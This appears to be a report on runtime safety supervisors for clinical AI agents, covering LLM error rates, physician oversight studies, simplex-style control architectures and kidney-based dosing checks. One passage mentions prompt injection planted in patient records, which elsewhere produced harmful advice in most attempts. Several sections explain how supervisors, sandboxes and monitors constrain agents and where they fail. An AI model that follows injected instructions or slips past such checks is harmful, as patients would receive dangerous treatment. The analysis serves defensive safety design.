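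A plan can omit a necessary step even when every order in it is sound. American sepsis rules, for example, require staff to take blood cultures before they give antibiotics, because the antibiotics can stop bacteria from growing in the sample. If an agent's plan lists the antibiotics and fluids but not the cultures, no drug alert goes off, and by the time someone notices, the best time to take the sample has passed. Similarly, the enoxaparin plan would be unsafe, even with the right dose, if it included no further blood counts or kidney tests.

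### How common these errors are in clinical notes

The best-known rates for hallucinations (1.47%) and omissions (3.45%), which Zheng and colleagues quote, come from notes rather than treatment recommendations. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reports the primary study, in which language models wrote notes from transcripts of consultations and clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts. A preprint appeared in September 2024, so the models are at least two years old.

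The two percentages have different denominators. Clinicians found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences, and they found that the notes had wrongly left out information from 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences. Both rates sound low because they are per sentence. The average note, out of 450, had about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions.

Most of these errors were minor. The clinicians rated 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. That is roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. The study tried 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, and some did much worse than others. The better ones had lower rates of major errors than earlier research had reported for notes written by people.

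Hallucination rates in other published studies range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries. The checklist cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made errors in summaries of 100 visits, but the errors had a low potential for harm on average.

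Rates can be much higher when a model recommends treatment. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested six models on acute stroke, where treatment is urgent and some options can cause bleeding in the brain. Working alone, the models averaged a hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. Dividing the work among several cooperating agents lowered these to 20.6% and 24.5%. Studies define and count errors too differently for a direct comparison with the rates in notes, but a hospital should not use 1.47% to estimate how often an agent's treatment advice will be wrong.

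### The Imperial College simulation

If an error reaches the bedside, the next safeguard is the clinician who reads it. The closest test of this safeguard in intensive care is an experiment at Imperial College London, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 ICU physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ICU room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose an intravenous fluid rate and a noradrenaline dose for the next hour. A screen then showed what the physician believed was an AI recommendation, and the physician could revise the doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about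 to carry it out.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without an AI system. Each physician saw four safe and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe so that the physician would begin with some trust in the system. The researchers had told the physicians that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses of fluid, noradrenaline or both. They came with no warning and appeared as confident as the safe ones, which Festor and colleagues compare to the hallucinations of language models. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

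The physicians stopped 81.6% of the unsafe recommendations and 28.9% of the safe ones. (The article gives the first figure as 83%, but its separate figures for junior and senior physicians work out to 62 of 76, or 81.6%.) If requests for senior advice also count as catches, the physicians caught 92.1% of the unsafe recommendations.

The higher figure relies on the assumption that the senior colleague would have rejected the recommendation, but no senior colleague took part. Physicians already wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, compared with 57% after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one. Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for one more often than senior physicians (70% against 28%). How well this protects a patient depends on whether a senior doctor is available, which is less certain at night.

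Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for half of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations against 700. But they did not look significantly more at the system's explanations, and they did not go back to the chart or monitor to investigate. They seem to have recognised an extreme dose from the number itself. That would not help with the enoxaparin order, because 50 mg is an ordinary number and the evidence against it is on the laboratory page.

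The researchers also tested social pressure. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the recommendation. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had intended to stop.

Several features of the experiment probably made the physicians look better than they would on a ward. They had no time pressure and no other patients to worry about. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped. On the other hand, the physicians could not examine a real patient or watch the patient respond to treatment, both of which might have helped them.

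In the earlier example of a 20-bed ICU, the agent could make up to about 330 serious errors a year. If clinicians stopped 81.6% of them, about 60 would get through. Even at the favourable figure of 92.1%, about 26 would get through.

The physicians' rejection of safe advice is also a problem. If 10 of an agent's next 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and clinicians responded as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and about 286 of the safe ones. Some refusals of safe advice would be reasonable, because physicians in the study chose widely different doses for the same patient even before seeing any advice. But if clinicians find that nearly all the recommendations they stop were safe, they may start to trust the agent more, including when it is wrong.

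### Physicians who had trained to use AI

A randomised trial in Pakistan shows the limits of training physicians to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, they each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

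Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the second group's recommendations contained no planted error, so the effect of a flawed recommendation was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

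The trial report describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. This is probably part of the explanation. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done on their own. In the three altered cases, the comparison group received correct advice, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice. Even after 20 hours of training, the physicians did not reliably recognise the errors.

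*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial that tested whether warnings help, with 72 AI-trained physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. As before, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

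The result is encouraging for a runtime safety layer because the warnings concerned individual recommendations and reached the physician before the decision. However, the interval is wide, and the trial used written diagnostic cases. An anaesthetist whose patient's blood pressure is falling doesn't have the several minutes that a physician with six cases to solve can spend studying a yellow light.

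### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

Many hospitals and regulators nevertheless rely on clinicians to catch these errors. Under this arrangement, often called "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop", a clinician must review and approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ*, that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this arrangement, but argue that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and that patients cannot depend on it as a failsafe.

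In their example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the specialist accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they must document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Agreeing with the tool is therefore easier, even for a doctor with good grounds to disagree. The arrangement also assumes that clinicians already short of time and attention can reliably find errors in a system whose workings they cannot inspect.

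In a *Lancet* viewpoint discussed in HIFA's *The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human review to a formality. A brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* raises the concern that a doctor may unfairly be held legally responsible for a recommendation without enough understanding of how the system reached it or enough practical control over it. In the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a legal and policy expert compared the arrangement to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper.

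These are mostly arguments about how people behave under pressure, and the simulation only partly supports them. Physicians in the simulation stopped four-fifths of the unsafe recommendations, so their review was far from a formality, but they had several minutes for each patient. A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, sets out four conditions for human review to protect patients. Reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The doctor who signs the enoxaparin order has the authority and can easily change the dose, but may not have enough time to assess it, particularly if the agent has prepared 15 other orders for the same ward round.

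Defenders of the arrangement reply that clinicians know things that no software does. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* says AI cannot currently replace clinicians because of their awareness of the situation and their clinical experience. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, argues that central bodies can review a product and hospitals can test it locally, but much of the remaining governance work falls to the person in the room, who presumably knows the patient and the setting. The nurse in Nevada who refused to give fluids is an example.

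Clinicians may also interfere with good advice. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on an essay in *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms physicians alone, it also outperforms the two together. In those cases, human oversight could make care worse. This is somewhat plausible, since physicians in the simulation stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations. But the argument applies only where AI consistently outperforms physicians, which is a demanding condition. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI systems can beat physicians on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Even the best model in the anaesthesia test described earlier made too many serious errors to justify removing the anaesthetist.

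The two sides are often talking about different errors. For the woman with the clot, the information that makes the dose wrong is already in her record. Software can retrieve her age, weight and creatinine and do the same calculation for every order. A clinician can do it too, but may not think to when the dose looks normal. If her daughter mentions at the bedside that the woman hit her head in a fall yesterday, any anaesthetist or intensivist would think of bleeding in the brain before giving an anticoagulant. Software would miss this risk because the fall is not yet in the record.

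## Where a supervisor sits between the agent and the patient

Software can check a recommendation at almost any step between the patient's record and the drug entering a vein. In another invented case, a woman in an ICU after major surgery has a low potassium level of 3.1 mmol/L at 06:00, and a nurse gives her a dose of potassium. By 11:00 her kidneys have almost stopped producing urine, and a new blood sample shows 5.4 mmol/L, slightly above normal. At 11:15 an AI agent, still using the 06:00 result, recommends 40 mmol of potassium chloride infused over two hours. Her kidneys can no longer clear the excess, and too much potassium can stop the heart.

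### From the record to the pump

| Checking point | What is visible | What a check can still stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record, as the agent reads it | The age, units and source of each value, and whose it is | An old or mismatched result, before the agent uses it | Bad reasoning from good data |
| The agent's working steps | Each search, calculation and call to another program | A forbidden action or a faulty calculation | A harmful plan built from acceptable steps |
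| Finished recommendation | Drug, dose, rate and stated reasons, next to the record | The whole proposal, before a clinician reads it | Facts that nobody has entered; later changes by the clinician |
| Clinician's review | The recommendation, the record and the patient | Anything, by refusing to sign | Plausible errors, especially under time pressure |
| Order system | The signed order | The order, before a nurse acts on it | Spoken orders; the agent's reasoning |
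| Infusion pump | The drug and rate that the nurse programs | The infusion, before or after it starts | The diagnosis and the laboratory results |

In the potassium case, a check on the incoming data could reject the 06:00 result because the record holds a newer one. If that check missed it, a supervisor that receives the finished recommendation could look up the latest potassium and flag the conflict. After that, the error gets harder to catch. ICUs commonly give 20 mmol an hour for low potassium, so the rate would look normal to a hurried doctor, and a pump that only checks the rate against the drug's limit would probably accept it.

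If a hospital can check a recommendation only once, the best time is just before the clinician reads it, when it is complete but has not yet influenced anyone. If a second check is possible, the supervisor should check the order again at signing, because the clinician may change the dose or sign an hour later, when the patient's condition is different.

If the agent's plan leaves out a repeat potassium test, a supervisor at any of these points can detect the omission only by comparing the plan with a list of steps the patient's condition calls for.

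### What staff do outside the order system

The route in the table is simpler than the work in a real unit. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) maps how staff give infusions in a 20-bed ICU at a teaching hospital in the English Midlands. Between September 2018 and May 2019, clinicians from the unit worked with specialists in safety, IT and human factors to break the job into 38 activities and find out why people do them differently from one occasion to the next. The study was part of a project on autonomous infusion technology, which the University of York summarises in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*.

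In an emergency, a doctor may order a drug aloud and write the prescription later. When an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, a nurse may continue it, expecting a new order. Some written orders list only "fluids", with no rate. A very sick patient can receive 10 to 20 infusions at once through a few lines, and some of the drugs cannot share a line. Nurses then decide which drug goes first, and sometimes run one faster than normal to free the line for the next.

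A supervisor that reads only orders would miss much of this. Suppose the doctor ordered the woman's first dose of potassium aloud and has not yet written it up, and the 11:00 sample is still in the laboratory. The order system shows low potassium and no treatment, so the agent's recommendation looks right. The nurse's note may be the only record of the dose, so the supervisor needs the record of drugs given as well as the orders.

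One unit required a second nurse to check each infusion before it started. Staff sometimes skipped the check or did it afterwards, and the two nurses often checked together instead of independently. One reason was that leaving a patient to check another patient's infusion carries its own risk. A hospital that adds a software supervisor and expects the remaining human checks to happen as written may overestimate how well its patients are protected. The supervisor may also cause harm if it blocks a workaround that a patient needs.

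Furniss and colleagues studied one unit, which used paper prescription charts, and deliberately left out ordinary mistakes such as picking up the wrong drug. Their study shows how practice departs from the official process, but not how often this happens or how many patients it harms. Electronic prescribing would remove some of these departures, though probably not spoken orders during a resuscitation. The University of York project's recommendations include hazard analysis of the whole clinical pathway or system, and designs that allow for variation in how people work.

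### Six requirements

Every consequential action has to pass through the supervisor, because an agent that can also write directly to the order system can bypass the check. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* that the operating system enforce this. Each agent would run in an isolated environment with a fixed set of approved tools, and the system would block direct file access, outside network connections and newly loaded code, regardless of the model's output. Safety instructions in the prompt offer less protection. The safety reminder in the Mount Sinai study reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them.

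The supervisor must also read the patient's record directly. If it relies on the agent's summary and the agent has invented a creatinine of 0.9, both programs will use the false value. Free text in the record can also contain a prompt injection, an instruction planted in the data that a language model may follow. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which such attacks produced harmful medical advice in 94.4% of attempts. A supervisor that compares a potassium value from a laboratory field with a number is not vulnerable to this attack, although it will still accept a wrong value that someone has typed in.

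A supervisor should be simpler than the agent, so that engineers can examine it thoroughly, and it should fail for different reasons than the agent does. Two copies of the same language model may well misread the same note. A short program that calculates creatinine clearance would fail for other reasons, such as a mistyped weight.

The answer has to arrive while it is still useful. In the anaesthesia test described earlier, the longest acceptable wait was 30 seconds, which in practice would have to cover both the agent and the supervisor. Zheng and colleagues expect most rule checks to be quick database lookups, and their design never skips a contraindication check to save time. They have not measured how long the checks take on ICU workloads.

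The supervisor also needs a defined scope, and it must report when a proposal falls outside that scope. If it has no rules for a new drug, it should return "not checked", because a clinician who sees no warning may assume that the dose has passed.

Finally, the supervisor must record the data it used, the version of each rule, its decision and the clinician's response. Zheng and colleagues propose that the log distinguish a justified override, in which an authorised clinician departs from a flexible rule and gives a reason, from a failure to enforce a strict rule. Without that distinction, a reviewer investigating an injury could not tell a clinician's deliberate decision from a software fault.

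### The simplex architecture

Control engineers developed the simplex architecture for a similar problem. They wanted the performance of a complex controller but could not prove it safe. In this design, the complex controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor watches the machine's state and, when danger approaches, switches control to a much simpler safe controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to efforts to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update them during operation.

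The Boeing 777 has a version of this arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main controller can fly the aircraft efficiently under a wide range of conditions, while a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the 747's design.

The guarantee rests on choosing the right moment to switch. Let *S* be the set of acceptable states. The recovery region *R* is a smaller set inside *S*, made up of the states from which the safe controller can always regain control without leaving *S*. At each check, the monitor works out the next state, *x*ₖ₊₁, that the complex controller's command would produce:

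- if *x*ₖ₊₁ is in *R*, the command goes ahead;
- if not, the safe controller takes over immediately.

The machine is still in *R* when control switches, so the safe controller can keep it in *S*. This holds regardless of how the complex controller works or why it failed.

For a noradrenaline pump, *S* might be a mean blood pressure between 60 and 100 mmHg. The drug takes a little time to act, so *R* has to be narrower, perhaps 65 to 90. If the complex controller's next rate would take the pressure above 90, a simple controller takes over and adjusts the rate in small steps, using only the pressure reading. These numbers are illustrative, and a real monitor would also need to account for blood loss and other drugs.

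The safe controller does not have to be as capable as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, in which the complex controller proposes actions and the safety mechanism determines whether they can affect the physical world.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft, and the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. This is relevant to medicine because standard treatments do not come with proofs either. But any such check has to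 predict what a command will do, and engineers can predict an aircraft's motion far more accurately than a patient's response to a drug.

### Why care plans are harder to supervise

The aircraft design's separation of capability from authority carries over well to clinical agents. A supervisor can reject a dose in a care plan without being able to write the plan, just as the 747's control laws do not need to fly a 777 efficiently. Most of the rest of the design carries over only to narrow tasks such as setting a pump rate.

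A simple supervisor can compare a pump rate with a limit because the rate is a number, and the rate's main effect shows up on the patient monitor within minutes. It cannot do this with a care plan that reads "continue anticoagulation, review if bleeding". Either the agent has to submit its proposals in fixed fields for drug, dose, route and time, or another program has to extract those details from the text. If that program is a language model, the trusted part of the system is no longer simple.

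A monitor that watches the patient's condition may also react too late. After the enoxaparin overdose in the earlier example, vital signs could have stayed normal for days. For such errors, the supervisor has to check the order before the patient's condition changes.

Care plans also lack an obvious safe controller to fall back on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes some engineered systems in which a backup continuously calculates a safe response that can take over at any time. In medicine, doing nothing is often dangerous, as the NOHARM results showed. A supervisor that refuses a treatment therefore needs an accepted alternative for that patient, and for many plans nobody has defined one.

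### Four published designs

| Design | Input | Checks | Output | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-first runtime (Zheng and colleagues) | Clinician's request, patient record, coded guidelines | Contraindications, patient-specific limits, medical coding, sources, access rights, uncertainty | Refusal, logged warning or request for confirmation, plus a file of evidence | Vision paper; no implemented system |
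| Clinical Harness | The agent's proposed step, data and position in the care pathway | Whether the tool is registered, suits this patient and has valid inputs | Permission, a block or referral to a clinician | Architectural specification |
| Dosing-advice specification | Proposed dose, allergies, current drugs | Approved citation, contraindications, separation of patients' data | Permission, or a block and an entry in an urgent review queue | Worked example; related prototype outside medicine |
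| Clinical pathways as safety specifications | Vital signs, device events, a robot's sensors | Range, timing and order of care, and the expected response to treatment | Alert with severity and confidence | Concept with an invented one-day trace |

Zheng and colleagues in Singapore propose building the checks into the program that plans and runs the agent's steps, instead of filtering its final text. In their main example, a clinician asks for treatment options for bowel cancer with a particular mutation in the KRAS gene. A language model might suggest cetuximab, which doctors should not give to patients with that mutation. The program would look up the mutation, check it against the drug's class, and replace the recommendation with a logged warning. They would turn only the clear-cut parts of guidelines into strict rules and leave the rest to clinical judgement.

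*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which tools an agent may use. Each tool has a card that lists its intended patients, required inputs, exclusions and known failures. An agent can propose a next step, but the Harness blocks it if the tool has no card or the patient falls outside the card's limits. The worked example uses nine tools for osteoporosis care, from screening to follow-up after surgery. Osteoporosis decisions can usually wait days or weeks, so the example provides little evidence on whether the design would be fast enough for intensive care. The team plans to validate each tool separately and then run a shadow trial, in which the system would process live data without affecting care.

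The dosing-advice specification comes from *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026). A separate program would intercept every call the agent makes to another program and apply the written rules. Every dosing recommendation would need at least one citation from an approved pharmacology collection. A clinical safety committee would own the rules, and the medical director and the head of information security would have to approve any changes. Kumar and Jha are building a prototype of their general approach, but it is for agents that load data into business databases, and they report no measured results.

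Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, would check the care itself, using a monitor on a ward robot that cannot edit its own rules. A clinician's pathway becomes a set of timed conditions, such as a systolic blood pressure between 110 and 140 mmHg at each measurement. The monitor scores each reading by its distance from the nearest limit:

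σ = min(BP − 110, 140 − BP)

A pressure of 152 gives σ = −12, and a negative value means a violation. The monitor reports its confidence separately, so staff can tell a severe problem from an uncertain one.

The monitor has to delay some of its verdicts. Under the pathway, blood pressure should fall one to three hours after each pill. In the invented trace, the robot treats an extra pill at 21:02 as possible tampering, partly because blood pressure doesn't fall afterwards. At 21:02, however, the monitor could have detected only that the pill exceeded the daily allowance of two.

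The enoxaparin order shows how much these systems depend on the rules people write for them. The Singapore group's example rule for kidney function would let it through, as described earlier. Kumar and Jha's example would probably pass it too, because the agent could cite a genuine source for the standard dose, and the contraindication check covers allergies and current drugs but not kidney function. The Harness would block the order only if the dosing tool's card excluded patients with kidney function this poor. Franchini and colleagues' monitor could flag the second injection of the day if a clinician had written a once-daily pathway, but only after a nurse had given it. Any of these designs could include a better rule if someone thought of it beforehand.

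### A supervisor can fail too

A supervisor adds to the software a hospital already runs, and it can fail too. The control engineering paper *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safe controller both run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

Whether a supervisor is worth adding depends largely on whether it misses the same errors as the clinicians. If clinicians missed 18.4% of serious errors, as they did in the Imperial College simulation, about 60 a year would get past them at the earlier upper limit of 330. Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of the 330 and passes the other 66 to the clinicians. If the two checks fail independently, the clinicians miss 18.4% of those 66, and about 12 errors a year reach patients. But if the supervisor catches only errors that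 the clinicians would have caught anyway, all 60 still reach patients.

Clinicians may also pay less attention because they trust the supervisor. In the independent case, their own catch rate would have to fall from 81.6% to about 8% to cancel the benefit and return the total to 60. However, the 80% is an assumption, and the calculation ignores false blocks, in which the supervisor stops a sound recommendation. A false block on noradrenaline could injure a patient within minutes.

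Engineers can reduce the risk that one fault affects both the agent and its supervisor by separating them. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of simplex that puts the monitor and safe controller on a different processor, so that they keep working even if malware takes over the complex controller. A hospital could run the supervisor on its own server, with its own drug database and read-only access to the patient record. If the supervisor crashes, the agent should lose its permission to act and staff should get an alert. Staff would then prescribe without the agent, as they do now.

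Separate hardware does not help if the supervisor's rules are wrong. A doctor who misremembers a dosing threshold may harm a few patients before a colleague notices, but a supervisor with the wrong threshold repeats the mistake for every patient the rule applies to. Zheng and colleagues propose running each new set of rules on past patients' records and counting how often it blocks sound orders or allows harmful ones. They suggest starting with a single class of rule on real ICU or cancer cases and measuring its drawbacks as well as the errors it catches.

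## Checking an order against dosing rules and current patient data

The most familiar check a supervisor can run compares a drug order with written rules and the patient's own data. Hospitals have used versions of it for years in order systems and infusion pumps, so there are measurements from millions of real infusions. There is similar data for few other parts of a runtime safety layer. The check should catch errors like the enoxaparin order described earlier, 50 mg every 12 hours for an 80-year-old woman with poor kidney function. Whether it does depends on which rules someone has written and which creatinine result the program finds.

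### From a line of text to a verdict

Suppose the agent writes "enoxaparin 50 mg SC q12h for DVT", meaning an injection under the skin every 12 hours for a clot in a deep vein. The supervisor must split this order into drug, dose, unit, route and frequency. A short program can parse an order this tidy, but it would have trouble parsing "enoxaparin 1 mg/kg, hold evening dose if line comes out". A language model parsing that order might drop the condition.

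Even a simple program that searches for keywords can misread text. *Supplementary Table 1* lists 31 problems that the developers of an experimental chain of clinical AI agents had logged by March 2026, using only invented patients. In one entry, a program searched a reviewing agent's report for the word "dissent". The word appeared in the agent's explanation of why it agreed, so the program recorded an objection.

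It is safer for the agent to fill in the fields directly and for the record system to generate the clinician's text from them. Otherwise, a clinician could approve a sentence that reads "every 12 hours" while the supervisor checks a field that reads "once daily".

The program then matches the drug to a standard code, so that a rule about enoxaparin works whether the order uses that name, Lovenox (its brand name in the United States) or Clexane (its brand name in many other countries). Many American systems use RxNorm, a public catalogue that assigns a code to each drug, strength and form. The program also needs data identifying enoxaparin as an anticoagulant, or it will not detect that the patient already receives another one. If the program mistakes hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, for the similarly named antihistamine hydroxyzine, every later step will check the wrong drug. *The need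 for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* describes a safeguard that identifies incorrect drug names in software that translates reports of drug side effects. If the supervisor finds no match, it should return "not checked".

Next, the program fetches the patient's weight, kidney function, allergies and current drugs from the record. In the project behind the register, a language model once left one of a patient's ten drugs out of the care plan, so the developers had an ordinary program copy the full drug list from the record and look up which laboratory results each drug requires, such as potassium and creatinine for the heart drug digoxin. But their invented records lacked the field that shows whether a patient still takes a drug, so they could not test whether the program tells current prescriptions from old ones. Allergy lists can also be ambiguous, because an empty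 list can mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked about them.

Once it has the data, the program applies its rules and returns pass, warn or block, along with the reason and the values it used. A correct result is useless if no other software reads it. The same developers wrote a function that calculated each patient's age from the date of birth but forgot to connect it to the agents, so the language model kept calculating ages itself and gave one patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another.

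### The kidney rule

The table shows how five common checks would treat the enoxaparin order. The dose range is illustrative.

| Check | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | All fields filled in, and the dose is a positive number | Pass |
| Usual range | 50 mg against 20 to 150 mg for an adult | Pass |
| Weight | 50 mg / 48 kg = 1.04 mg/kg, against 1 mg/kg on the label | Pass |
| Allergies and other drugs | No heparin allergy and no second anticoagulant on record | Pass |
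| Kidney function | Creatinine clearance against the label's threshold of 30 mL/min | Warn or block |

The last check uses the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which estimates creatinine clearance in mL/min from age in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

For this patient:

(140 − 80) × 48 / (72 × 1.6) × 0.85 ≈ 21 mL/min

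The result is below the threshold, so the program can flag the order and show the label's alternative, 48 mg once a day. This check needs only a few lines of code and no language model, and the same inputs always produce the same output.

The rule has to specify its formula, because a rule that used her eGFR instead would approve the order. A fixed threshold also treats a patient at 29 differently from a patient at 31, even though they clear the drug at almost the same speed.

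The formula is even less reliable in intensive care because it assumes that creatinine is steady. When kidneys fail suddenly, creatinine takes a day or more to climb, and in the meantime the formula overestimates kidney function. It can also overestimate clearance in patients who have lost muscle during a long stay, because less muscle produces less creatinine. In an ICU, passing the kidney rule is therefore weaker evidence that a dose is safe than it would be in a clinic.

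### When the data are wrong

If the supervisor retrieves the creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL from the day the woman arrived instead of this morning's 1.6, the formula gives about 42 mL/min and the same rule passes the order. In her case, the formula reduces to 34 divided by the creatinine, so any creatinine below about 1.13 mg/dL would let the double dose through.

Her kidney function may be even worse than 21, because creatinine that doubles within days is a sign of acute kidney injury and may still be rising. A supervisor that reads the old value could do more harm than having no supervisor, because the doctor would see an approved dose.

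One remedy is to check the age of each result. The program in *Supplementary Table 1* classifies a result as current for up to 48 hours, recent for up to 7 days, stale for up to 30 days and "profoundly stale" after that. The developers added these classes after a language model described the age of identical data differently from run to run, including as "11 weeks" and "76 days". These limits are far too long for intensive care. In the earlier potassium example, a result from 06:00 was dangerously out of date by 11:15. A hospital would need a separate limit for each test, perhaps 24 hours for creatinine and much less for potassium while a patient is receiving it, and shorter limits for patients whose condition is changing quickly.

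Labelling a result as stale does little unless a rule acts on the label. In a problem one project still had open in March 2026, its fixed rules rated a case green even though the invented patient had 24-day-old laboratory results and was about to have a dose increased. The case ended up red only because a second language model happened to flag it. For the woman with the clot, a supervisor that finds no creatinine result from the past day should withhold its pass and request a new test.

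Errors in units can be harder to spot. American laboratories usually report creatinine in mg/dL and most European laboratories in µmol/L, so the same sample may read 1.6 or 141. If the program took 141 for mg/dL, it would calculate a clearance of 0.24 and block almost every order, and someone would soon complain. A wrong unit for weight could go unnoticed. The patient weighs 48 kg, or 106 pounds. If a nurse types 106 into the kilogram field, her estimated clearance rises to 47 and the order passes the kidney rule. The agent, reading the same field, would recommend about 105 mg every 12 hours, which would also pass the weight rule. She would receive more than four times the daily amount on the label.

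A plausibility check could catch this by comparing each value with the patient's earlier ones. A weight that jumps from 48 to 106 between two entries is almost certainly a mistake. A creatinine that falls from 1.6 to 0.8 overnight in a patient who is not on dialysis is also suspicious, and the sample may have come from someone else. But critically ill patients can have extreme results, so the program should ask for confirmation of a surprising value rather than discard it.

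Patient identity needs to be checked both in the software and at the bedside. Kumar and Jha's dosing specification bars information about one patient from queries in a session about another. That would not help if someone had put the wrong name on a blood tube. A supervisor also cannot rely on staff always following the barcode procedures meant to match patients with drugs. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* cites a study of 5,793 drug administrations with barcode scanning, in which observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7%. This figure covers all kinds of workarounds, and the reasons are often practical, such as a damaged label or a scanner that will not reach the bed.

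The program should also take into account the source of each value. Many ICU patients cannot stand on a scale, so the recorded weight may be a guess, a relative's estimate or a measurement that includes several litres of excess fluid. A value may also be missing because of a software fault. In the register, one agent received "Social History: N/A" while another received the patient's actual history, because the first agent's software did not recognise that category of entry. Text in the record can also mislead an agent, as described earlier.

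### Hard limits, soft limits and infusion pumps

The hospital has to decide how strictly to enforce each rule. A hard limit blocks the order, and nobody can override it at the point of care. A soft limit triggers a warning that an authorised clinician can override. Hospitals have the most experience with both types of limit in smart infusion pumps.

A smart pump contains a drug library, which lists drugs with their concentrations and dose limits. Each hospital adapts the library to its own care units. When a nurse selects a drug and enters a dose, the pump's dose-error reduction software compares the dose with the limits. For example, a library might set a soft limit for noradrenaline at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and a hard limit at 2. The nurse would have to confirm a dose of 0.6, and the pump would reject a dose of 5.

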